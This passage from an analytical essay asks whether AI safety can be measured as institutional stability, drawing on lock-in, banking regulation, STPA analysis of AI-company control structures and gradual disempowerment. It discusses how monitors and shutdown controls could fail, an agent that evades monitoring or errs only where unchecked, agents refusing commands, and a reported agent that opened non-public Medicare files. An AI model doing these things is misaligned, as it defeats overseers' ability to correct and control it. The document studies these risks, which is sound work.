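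This damages the reply less than it seems to, because a safety limit needs only a minimum that most people accept, and they can agree on one without ranking everything above it. The same paper accepts that avoiding suffering is a shared basis for morality, and that people broadly agree humanity should survive. But such a minimum leaves out a great deal. For example, a country could have a low death rate, a growing economy and little unrest while denying a tenth of its people the right to vote.

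### A capacity to correct errors

Perhaps the thing to protect is society's ability to detect, contest and correct errors, rather than an outcome. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that gradually losing this ability may be the most serious failure of AI safety. They describe several ways to lose it. Users who have received many good answers stop checking them. A polished summary hides how weak its evidence was. A reviewer still signs every decision but has no time to disagree with any. They call this last case "fictional human oversight".

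This is the most attractive version of the criterion, because nobody has to list all the acceptable outcomes in advance. But someone still has to define an error. Kasneci and Kasneci propose, as one indicator, the share of materially wrong outputs that an organisation corrects before anyone acts on them. Measuring that share requires a standard for right answers, as does measuring the share of uncaught errors in the insurers' formula. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) has the same difficulty. It calls for systems to be correctable instead of perfect, and one of its conditions is that any drift towards misalignment produces signals that people can detect. Drift away from misalignment might produce signals too, and people can't tell the two apart without a standard.

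*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) comes closer to a neutral definition because it describes a procedure. Someone with evidence against a decision must be able to record it and bring it to a responsible authority. The authority must give a reasoned answer that others can review, and must have the power to act on it. An institution may keep the disputed system if it documents its reasons and can still reverse its decision. An advisory panel fails the test if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

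None of this specifies which decisions are right, but the procedure begins with a "substantiated challenge" and leads to a change "where warranted", and applying either phrase requires judgement. Without that judgement, an office could pass by rejecting every complaint with a well-argued letter. Such an office might do more harm than one with no complaints procedure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that a public register of objections can reassure people so much that institutions feel free to hand more decisions to AI.

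Society could also keep several standards without choosing between them. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that every way of detecting errors misses some, so AI should help people compare these ways without reducing them to one. In a benefits office, an accountant may notice overpayments that a doctor overlooks, while the doctor notices sick people whom the office has turned away. Using both standards makes it less likely that everyone misses the same error. But if the accountant calls a payment a mistake and the doctor says that stopping it would be a mistake, the office still has to decide whose judgment to act on. Their disagreement may not involve an error, since *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that some disagreements arise because several interpretations are plausible.

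### Irreversible decisions

Irreversibility looks easier to define neutrally, because people can often see that a decision is irreversible even if they don't know whether it was right. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a $500 million trade made with a single keystroke, which is irreversible but raises no moral puzzle.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* bases its account of safety on this property. It defines an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial or political. Under its proposal, AI would have no authority over such decisions and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters. AI systems could expand their own powers only slowly without outside approval. Part of the paper's argument, like Großmann's, is that even rare failures add up when AI takes enough actions.

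According to the paper's main theorem, human institutions keep ultimate control under these restrictions even if nobody can prove that the AI is always right. The theorem therefore doesn't need a standard for good decisions, but it does need the restrictions to hold, and that partly depends on how models behave. For example, the OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on the Medicare site had no authority to do so. The dependence could be greater for a much more capable agent, which, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes, would have to accept constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values doing so, this is "the alignment problem restated". The alternative is a barrier that no amount of intelligence can get round, and nobody has demonstrated one.

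Not everything should be reversible. Few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easy to undo. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions should stay open and who may reopen them. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) makes the question of who may reopen a decision part of its definition. In its example, a group of AI agents runs a delivery network, and every update has to leave an authorised way to stop deliveries into a closed region. Reopening the region requires new authority. An intruder who could halt the deliveries would make the network easier to stop without making it safer.

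The capacity reply is still useful because it replaces a list of right answers with rules about who may complain, what counts as evidence and who decides. Those rules set a standard for how institutions should behave, but give much less guidance on the behaviour of each model.

### Can each exist without the other?

If stability and good conduct are different properties, it should be possible to have either one without the other. Some governance assessments already assume this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), for example, lists legitimacy, the ability to correct AI, and institutional resilience among six separate dimensions, and an arrangement can satisfy five and fail the sixth.

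For this test, an order is stable if its institutions and rules survive likely shocks, and its conduct is good if its institutions and AI systems treat people acceptably.

| | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | An insurer with an accurate model and two separate teams that recheck claims | A slave society whose institutions defeat every attempt to change it |
| Unstable | An insurer with an accurate model, no checks and years of luck | Saint-Domingue, a slave colony that a revolution overthrew |

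The stable and good insurer gets one claim in a thousand wrong, and its staff catch 97 percent of those errors. If one team goes on strike, the other takes over.

The lucky insurer uses the same model and checks nothing. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a change, such as a redesigned form, that would ruin its decisions and bankrupt it. The chance of 20 good years in a row is

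0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a long run of good conduct is what one should expect even though nothing protects it. International order may contain larger examples. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* describes nuclear deterrence as a fragile balance that has prevented catastrophe so far and depends on constant vigilance. Few people would call threats of nuclear war good conduct, but decades of peace between the nuclear powers are no proof that the peace was stable.

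In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people began an uprising in 1791 that destroyed the slave system and led to independence. The instability of the old order helped them, but it would have been a defect under a criterion based on stability alone.

### Lock-in

The remaining case, a bad order that nobody can overturn, matters most for AI. Many slave societies lasted for centuries, but none was permanent. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century lock in*, observes that many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever but could not.

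In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the obstacles. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call an important feature of the future locked in when it was uncertain before some moment and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Their main concern is the lock-in of values, after which everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and nobody with different values is likely to gain power.

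They give several reasons why governments have failed to last. Foreign armies invaded, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Rulers died and their successors wanted something else. New technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials turned against the regime. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. AI systems need not die, and a ruler who used them as soldiers and officials would no longer depend on people who might change sides.

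The institution would also have to remember what it was for. It could store its founders' values in AI minds and keep copies in many places. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and more copies would reduce it further. To stop its AI systems from gradually changing their goals, the institution could reset them often, or ask a fresh copy to judge hard cases. In the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might lead to new values and bring philosophy to a halt.

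All these methods detect and reverse deviations. The institution would therefore be excellent at correcting errors, if an error is defined as any departure from the founders' values. If the founders approved of slavery, the institution would correct sympathy for the enslaved as an error.

Such an institution would need AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend, and every model in it could pass every test its owners set. So good conduct in the table cannot mean obedience. A theory that treats safety as a property of the model therefore faces its own version of the circularity objection, because it has to specify whose intentions a well-behaved model should follow.

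The Forethought report makes claims about what would be feasible, not what will probably happen. It expresses the most confidence in millions of years of stability on Earth, because a society willing to give up all progress could avoid many causes of change. It expresses less confidence that AI systems can be made to keep the intended values. It also doesn't treat lock-in as always bad, since people might want to make some basic human rights permanent.

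### A society that had stabilised slavery

Suppose Britain had set up institutions of this kind in 1780, when slavery was legal in its colonies. The government might have chosen the sugar harvest, tax revenue and public order as its essential variables. A revolt in Jamaica would then count as a perturbation, and the return of the plantations to work would count as recovery. The deaths of enslaved people would hardly affect these variables as long as ships brought more captives. An inspector who measured only those variables would have judged the society resilient.

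HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, considers the campaign against slavery one of the most important changes of values in history. According to the *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, he thinks slavery might still be widespread if a small group of moral radicals had not opposed it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that this account leaves out revolution, war and government payments to slaveowners. However much each contributed, slavery ended because of pressures that the imagined institutions would have absorbed. They would have treated the radicals as a source of drifting values and the revolutions as threats to order.

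Slavery is an easy example because almost everyone now knows it was wrong. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) asks how technology should be designed when a whole society is in moral error, and mentions the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that some institutions can make such errors less likely. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a moral error that people could make in future. A company might create AI systems that are persons according to some respectable theories of consciousness, and then delete one that costs $10 a month to run because it probably isn't a person. If those theories are right, the company has killed someone. A governing system that treats AI only as a danger to humans doesn't track anything that would reveal this.

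### Stable rules and the status quo

Stability helps people who want to change things as well as those who already have power. Both need rules that last, because it is hard to cooperate under rules that may soon disappear.

Suppose two AI companies can share warnings about security flaws. In each round, both earn 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. A company that takes the other's warnings and shares none earns 5, while the other earns 0. Each company shares until the other cheats, and then never shares again. Let q be the chance that the rules survive to another round, and assume that the arrangement is worth nothing once they change. The expected value of continuing to share is

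3 / (1 − q)

and the expected value of cheating is

5 + q / (1 − q)

Sharing is worth at least as much as cheating if q is 0.5 or more. When q is 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and cheating 14, but when q is 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Rapid technological change can lower q. It can also make future payoffs so uncertain that the companies can't tell whether cooperation is worthwhile.

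However, the same calculation applies to a cartel. The AI-run companies that divided a market between them in the *Institutional AI* experiment were also cooperating, at the buyers' expense. Lasting rules help whoever they allow to cooperate, and that cooperation may harm others.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects more broadly to governing AI through existing law. It argues that modern societies have no single set of moral and civic values, and that treating unequal people as equal before the law hides and authorises their inequality. It predicts that regulation on this basis will produce "legalised inequality and exploitation". The abolition of slavery in the British Empire is mixed evidence for this view. Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire through an ordinary law in 1833, but it set aside £20 million for the slaveowners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

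A possible compromise is to stabilise the ways of making changes and leave everything else open. The Forethought report suggests an institution that resists all pressures except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill's "long reflection" is similar. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him describing it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people could reflect and debate.

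But a procedure for change can also protect the status quo. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 US states. A constitutional amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, or 25, and only 18 were free. The procedure was open, lawful and stable, but it could not abolish slavery unless at least seven slave states agreed. Enslaved people, who had the strongest complaint, had no vote on an amendment. They could not turn to the federal courts either, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1857, when Dred Scott sued for his freedom, that Black Americans were not citizens and could not sue there.

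### What remains distinct

The table has a case in every cell only because "stable" meant that the institutions last. Suppose it means instead that no more than ten wrongful decisions a month go uncorrected, and that the number soon falls back to ten or fewer after a shock. The slave society then no longer counts as stable, however long it lasts, because it wrongs people every day and never corrects this. The lucky insurer stays in its cell because it meets the limit now, with ten uncorrected errors a month, but would not meet it after a change of forms. A company can also be stable and behave badly for a while, for example if a faulty update leads to hundreds of wrong refusals and the staff reverse them all within two weeks.

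The mere survival of institutions is entirely distinct from good conduct, but it isn't a test of safety. Stability that bears on safety needs a standard of conduct in its definition. It still differs from conduct in definition, because two people can agree on every case of wrongful treatment and disagree about whether the governing system would correct it after a shock. An advocate of the systemic criterion has to publish the standard along with the test, and anyone who rejects the standard has a reason to reject the test.

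## Whether stability can be measured before it fails

Anyone who wants to use stability as a test of safety has to measure it before a shock occurs. Waiting for a shock is the surest way to find out whether an institution can recover from one, but if the institution fails, it is too late to help.

### Why a quiet record proves little

In 1987 the organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", meaning that nothing noticeable happens, but only because people keep making small corrections. His examples came from air traffic control and NASA, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019). Accident statistics look the same whether a controller steers two aircraft apart or has no aircraft to manage.

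NASA's space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate, found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The safe flights could not settle who was right. If the chance of a loss is p on every flight, the chance of n safe flights in a row is

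(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of failure was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, so the engineers had no reason to be surprised by them. That chance falls to 5 percent only when the risk reaches about 12 percent per flight, so the record ruled out only risks above that level with 95 percent confidence.

For longer records, this upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 months without an AI catastrophe, the limit on the monthly probability is 3/60, or 5 percent, which would mean a 46 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent a month would take 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a catastrophe. The true risk may be far below the limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side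 effect look more common than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every month, which is unlikely when companies release new models several times a year, and that somebody would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical trials, recommends that when a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a monitor detects only half of all incidents, the limit on the monthly risk after 60 months without a detected incident is 10 percent instead of 5. OpenAI's security team had no record of the Medicare breach for up to 54 days, so a chart of June's incidents drawn in July would have left it out.

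A record without failures can even weaken the work that produced it. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* warns that success makes people overconfident in current practices and so more likely to miss the next problem.

Some safety researchers would therefore count successes as well as accidents. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, contrast Weick's non-event with safety as a "dynamic event", which they associate with resilience engineering. Resilience engineers study how ordinary work goes right. In air traffic control, they would record how often controllers steer aircraft apart and with how much time to spare. An AI company could likewise record how often its staff block an agent's actions. But the number of blocked actions could double because the staff became more alert or because the agents became worse.

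### Signs of slower recovery

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is close to leaving its basin of attraction. Close to such a point, many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances, so the effects of successive disturbances pile up. Suppose each period's deviation from equilibrium is L times the last one, plus some random noise:

next x = Lx + noise

Once the variance of x has settled at a value V, it must equal L²V plus the variance of the noise. Solving for V gives

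V = noise variance / (1 − L²)

| L | Periods needed to halve a deviation | Variance of x if the noise variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | About 50 |

When L reaches 1, deviations no longer fade. L serves the same purpose as the spectral radius in Lai and colleagues' model of public trust.

Bigger shocks could also raise the variance. With L still at 0.5, the variance would reach 5.26 if the noise variance rose to 3.95. Analysts therefore also look at autocorrelation, the correlation between one period's deviation and the next. In this model autocorrelation equals L, however large the noise is.

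An advocate of the systemic criterion could use autocorrelation to measure institutions separately from models only if misbehaving models supplied the noise and institutions alone determined L. But when the second insurer retrained its model on decisions that its staff had let stand, the L of 0.3 depended on both the staff and the model's sensitivity to bad data.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), a review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, included a study of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Autocorrelation had risen before each change. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues later tested the idea by gradually adding largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake full of smaller fish and leaving a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

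Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that much of the historical evidence came from systems chosen because they had collapsed. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the few that collapsed by chance. The usual statistics gave false warnings unusually often for these systems, because a series of random setbacks before a collapse looks like slow recovery. Experiments repeated on several systems, with others left alone for comparison, avoid this bias.

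Even a real warning signal may be a poor guide to action when collapses are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 institutions will fail, and a warning appears in 80 percent of those and in 20 percent of the rest. That makes 8 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so an institution with a warning has only about a 4 percent chance of failing.

Sudden shocks give no warning of this kind. A large cyberattack can push a society into another regime while L stays at 0.5, and a new model can change L itself overnight. Slow decline may also go undetected. In the earlier example of a company whose safety target drifts upwards with the risk, the gap between risk and target recovers from small disturbances faster than it would with a fixed target, so a test based on that gap would miss the decline.

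### What AI companies could report

A test for slower recovery needs a long series of comparable figures. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw on what AI companies have published about supervising the agents that write code for them. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months. Anthropic described reviewing roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week. California requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of AI.

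With n observations, the standard error of an estimate of L is roughly

√((1 − L²) / n)

If the true value of L is 0.5, five monthly totals give a standard error of 0.39, so an estimate of 0.9 would not be unusual. With 60 observations, the standard error falls to 0.11. Collecting that many takes 14 months with weekly figures, five years with monthly figures or 15 years with quarterly summaries. In that time, the company will have replaced its models more than once, and probably its monitoring too.

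A series can also look steady for a bad reason. If reviewers have time for 30 summaries a week, they will read about 30 whether the monitors flag 35 cases or 350. The backlog would show the difference. In the simplest model of a queue, in which cases arrive and staff resolve them at random intervals, the average number of unresolved cases is

u / (1 − u)

where u is the workload as a share of capacity. This gives one case at 50 percent of capacity, nine at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. An office can therefore be close to breaking down while it still resolves every case it receives.

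Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies periodically report figures such as the amount of code agents submit relative to the capacity of human reviewers, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Current laws generally don't require this reporting. Publishing some of the figures in detail could help an attacker, so they propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

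### Banks and the banking system

Financial regulators have tried for decades to measure the stability of a whole system, starting from the same distinction between parts and whole. In a speech in 2000, Andrew Crockett, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, contrasted supervision that keeps each bank sound with supervision that limits the damage financial distress does to the economy. His colleague Claudio Borio developed the contrast in 2003. Both warned that a step that is prudent for one bank can be harmful when every bank takes it.

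Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8, and the rules require capital of at least 8 percent of assets. Asset prices then fall by 2 percent, leaving each bank with assets of 98, capital of 6 and a ratio of 6.1 percent. To get back to 8 percent, a bank can sell assets worth 23 and repay debt, leaving capital of 6 against assets of 75. Suppose also that every 100 of assets sold lowers prices by 1 percent. If one bank sells, the value of its remaining assets hardly changes and its ratio recovers to 7.8 percent. If all ten sell, prices drop by another 2.3 percent and each bank ends up at 5.8 percent, lower than before it sold, even though an inspector who examined the banks one at a time would have approved every sale.

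Borio and Mathias Drehmann argued in 2009 that a financial system is also hard to measure directly because it looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. In a boom, asset prices rise, few borrowers default and markets are calm, so the usual measures of risk improve while debts grow. For example, a loan of 80 on a house worth 100 is 80 percent of the house's value. If the price rises to 125, the same loan is 64 percent and looks safer. A new buyer can then borrow 100 on the same house, and if the price returns to 100, the house is worth no more than the loan.

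Something similar could happen to the supervision of AI. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and let exceptions to its access rules accumulate. Each decision is reasonable after a quiet year, but together they leave the company with fewer alerts and weaker protection.

Borio and Drehmann looked for signs of risk building up rather than signs of trouble, and found that banking crises often followed periods when credit and property prices had risen far above their long-run trends. International rules now use the gap between credit and its trend, both measured as a share of national income, as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested amount rises from zero at a gap of two percentage points to a maximum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at ten points. This indicator of stability therefore prompts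 a correction before anything has gone wrong. The amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity might be a comparable indicator for AI. But economists could test theirs against dozens of past banking crises, and there is no such history of AI catastrophes.

Regulators also use stress tests, which estimate what an imagined shock would do to banks. A major advantage is that regulators don't have to wait for a real shock. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a combined total of about $75 billion in capital. The published results helped restore confidence. However, a test covers only the shocks and reactions that its designers include. In August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest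 banks collapsed that October.

An AI company could run a comparable test by staging a breach and timing how long its staff take to detect it, stop the agent and warn the people affected. A drill that included Services Australia might have revealed that staff checked the inbox for tip-offs only once a day, but it would not have shown how the company behaves when a real warning threatens a product launch.

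### Inspecting the structure

An inspector can also look for weaknesses in a system's design. Leveson argues that accidents can happen without any component failing, so she developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts work through a system's feedback loops one control action at a time. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that older tools, many 50 to 70 years old, rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

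Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses an agent to write and run its own code. They first listed losses that the company would find unacceptable, including the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They then listed hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's capabilities. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, which in this case is that the safeguards must always match or exceed those capabilities.

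Next, the analysts drew the control structure. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers instruct the agent, and the agent changes the codebase. Downward arrows show control actions, such as changing the agent's permissions, and upward arrows show feedback, such as an alert.

They then took each control action and asked in which contexts it would be unsafe. For an engineer's command to shut down a running copy of the agent, the analysis gives these cases:

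| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent no longer responds to messages, and the engineer leaves it running |
| Giving the command | The engineer shuts down an agent that is working normally |
| Giving it at the wrong time | The engineer waits until the agent has refused several commands, or acts before it is clear that the agent is unresponsive |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | None, since a shutdown has no duration |

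In the last step, the analysts looked for reasons each unsafe action might occur. The safety team might shut down an agent too late because its approval procedure is slow or because the alert was waiting in a queue. A correct and timely command might also never reach the agent, or reach it without effect. Suppose an agent makes one change a minute and the monitor reports after 30 minutes, the delay OpenAI has published. The agent can then make 30 changes before anyone sees the first alert, even if the monitor, the staff and the off switch all work as intended.

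One of the study's two further methods was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts treat a written plan as a design and check whether it names a controller, an action and a source of feedback for every task. The researchers assembled such a plan from companies' published safety policies and from laws. They found that outsiders often can't verify from the public record who is responsible for what. The record mentions the power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. It names an executive who can allow a model's internal use before a full audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow that use.

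The STPA analysis led to a second finding, that delays in monitoring and approval can make a sound control action useless. The third finding, that safeguards can weaken through routine use without any of them failing, came from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a resilience engineering method that examines how ordinary variations in work combine. For example, a company might upgrade its model overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. An agent's code might gradually fill the codebase, including the tests, until reviewers see the agent's habits as normal. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may also confirm what the agent intended instead of checking what it did.

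These findings are hypotheses about what could go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so a duty that appears unassigned may belong to someone inside the company. They had no data on whether safeguards are wearing down, and they declined to rank the dangers by likelihood or severity. They also note that other analysts could draw different control structures from the same sources. Their version of FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, which would be false if an agent deliberately evaded monitoring.

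Structural inspection also requires some testing of the model, because an inspector can't otherwise check whether safeguards match its capabilities. An inspector can establish without a test that no one at a company has the power to shut an agent down, but needs one to establish that a shutdown procedure is fast enough.

### Model benchmarks and their limits

Companies usually test models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They can easily repeat these tests and use them to compare two models before either has done any harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they cover a narrow range. Of these, 170 (81 percent) tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a list of prompts that had fooled earlier models. Another 33 were designed to find new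 examples of risks researchers already anticipated, and only two were designed to find wholly unforeseen behaviour.

The scoring is often crude as well. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the benchmarks relied solely or mainly on a pass rate. By that measure, a model that answers five prompts out of 1,000 with usable instructions for a bomb scores better than one that answers ten with an insult. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their dividing lines.

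A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request, so it is not enough to estimate harm. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. Self-harm made up 0.05 percent of real requests and hate 0.14 percent. The model would therefore answer about 11 harmful requests about self-harm per million requests of all kinds, and about 69 involving hate.

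If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent by the rule of three, but only for inputs like those in the test. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers developed many failure statistics for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. Software failures are systematic, because they occur when certain conditions trigger flaws in the design. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a model can send it a million times, however high the model's average pass rate. Khlaaf proposes that developers define the conditions in which an AI system should work, as makers of self-driving cars do for roads and weather, and assess its risks within them.

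Carlucci and colleagues recommend using model tests and structural analysis together. A benchmark measures only how often a model fails, and STPA only traces how a failure could lead to a loss.

### When the measure becomes a target

If regulators reward a measure of stability, developers will have an incentive to raise their scores even when their systems become no more stable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Yu and colleagues apply the law to benchmarks because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed test without making it safer in use.

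Institutions can do the same with indicators of their own stability. Suppose a safety team receives 100 alerts a week. Forty are simple and take an hour each to resolve, and 60 are complicated and take 16 hours each, so the average is ten hours. If a regulator sets a target of two hours, the team could hire more people, or it could reclassify the complicated alerts as too minor to count. Reclassifying them would bring the average down to one hour but leave the most worrying cases unexamined. A company that promises fewer incidents can likewise make its systems safer or discourage its staff from reporting problems.

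Even an honest change in reporting can distort an early-warning test. If monthly figures vary independently and a company starts publishing three-month moving averages, the variance falls to a third and the autocorrelation rises from zero to two-thirds. The lower variance suggests a more stable system and the higher autocorrelation a less stable one, although the system hasn't changed.

Regulators can make manipulation harder by using several indicators, inspecting a random sample of the underlying cases, and changing the drills without notice. Outside evaluators with access to the raw records could see which alerts a team had reclassified. None of this helps much if the regulator itself wants good news, for example because it has promised voters that AI is under control.

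### Testing the check without counting the errors

The second insurer logged 97 caught errors, but the model might have made 100 or 200. Suppose the company secretly plants 100 wrong decisions among the claims. If the staff catch 97 of them, they are probably as careful as ever, and the model made about 100 errors. If they catch only 48 or 49, the model probably made about 200. The test measures how well the staff catch errors, and the company can run it without knowing how often the model is wrong.

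Planting 100 errors gives only a rough estimate of the share that staff miss. If they catch 97, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. For a model that makes 200 errors a month, that means between about 1 and 17 go uncorrected. Planting 1,000 errors would narrow the range, but staff would then have to spend more time on invented mistakes than on real ones. The method is also limited to errors a company can plant, such as wrong insurance decisions, which rules out testing with catastrophes.

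The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the planted errors are wrong names and dates, but the model invents plausible medical reasons for refusing treatment, the staff may catch nearly all the planted errors and few of the others. The company therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes, though not how many. Measuring stability can't be separated from measuring behaviour any further than this, and the method works only if the model doesn't adapt to the check. If the model made mistakes only where it predicted no close check, the staff would miss them, but their score on randomly planted errors wouldn't fall.

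## What happens when AI systems run the institutions that govern AI

Planted errors show how carefully the second insurer's staff check claims, provided the claims model doesn't adapt to the check. If the company replaces those staff with another AI model, the share of errors that nobody catches depends directly on how that model behaves, and one faulty update could make both models worse at the same time. A governing system that relies on models to do the governing can't stay stable regardless of how they behave.

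### Drift without misbehaviour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever seizes power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or refusing to buy something, and partly because the systems cannot run without them. A government needs citizens to earn taxable wages, staff its offices and serve in its army, so its leaders have a reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content even if the leaders care little about them.

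Suppose a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a third of all workers go on strike. The strike costs the government 20 percent of its revenue, so it saves money by granting a concession that costs 5 percent. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 5 percent of revenue, the same strike costs less than 2 percent, and the government saves money by refusing the concession.

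As AI takes over people's work, they lose this kind of influence. Their deliberate acts also count for less, because a boycott hardly matters to a company that doesn't need the people taking part. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as news that makes readers angry, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Loss of influence also spreads from one system to the next. For example, a company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that favour more replacement. In the worst case, humanity can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to feed itself.

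AI models can weaken an institution without breaking a rule or misleading anyone. For example, a planning ministry might ask its model to shorten the wait for decisions. The model recommends dropping public hearings, which add two months and rarely change the outcome. A year later, the finance ministry's model cuts the budget for hearings because nobody holds any. Both models did what their ministries asked, and testing either one would reveal no fault.

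*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes gradual disempowerment as ending in an equilibrium where people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have much power. Institutions treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and delegate more to AI, and people lose the skills they no longer use and eventually cannot contest the arrangement. This equilibrium might be very stable, like the locked-in societies that Forethought worries about. The theory is therefore a good reason to assess more than the AI model itself, but it also counts against using stability as the test of safety.

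Dependence can weaken a governing system well before that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch an AI system off and still be unable to afford it. Switching off makes sense financially if

q × H > D

where q is the chance that the system has a serious fault, H is the harm the fault would do, and D is the cost of the disruption. If a benefits agency sees a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cost $100 million, the expected harm is $10 million. The agency should switch the system off if its staff can still make payments by hand and the disruption costs $5 million. If the experienced staff have left and the disruption costs $50 million, it should leave the system running. The fault and the agency's legal powers are the same in both cases.

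### Whether people would let it happen

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether all of humanity would lose out. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems did earn. The post also questions how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth. They would know what was coming and be few enough to agree on a way to stop it.

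The post accepts that most other people could still lose their power to this small group. Its rough estimate, made after a couple of days' reading, is that total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The difference between total disempowerment and extreme concentration of power may not matter much to someone with no savings. Even people who own shares depend on a government to enforce their rights, and they would have no wages to live on if it stopped.

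Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in the rates. But British kings noticed they were losing their powers. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, so the history also supports the post's view that powerful people resist when they are about to lose control.

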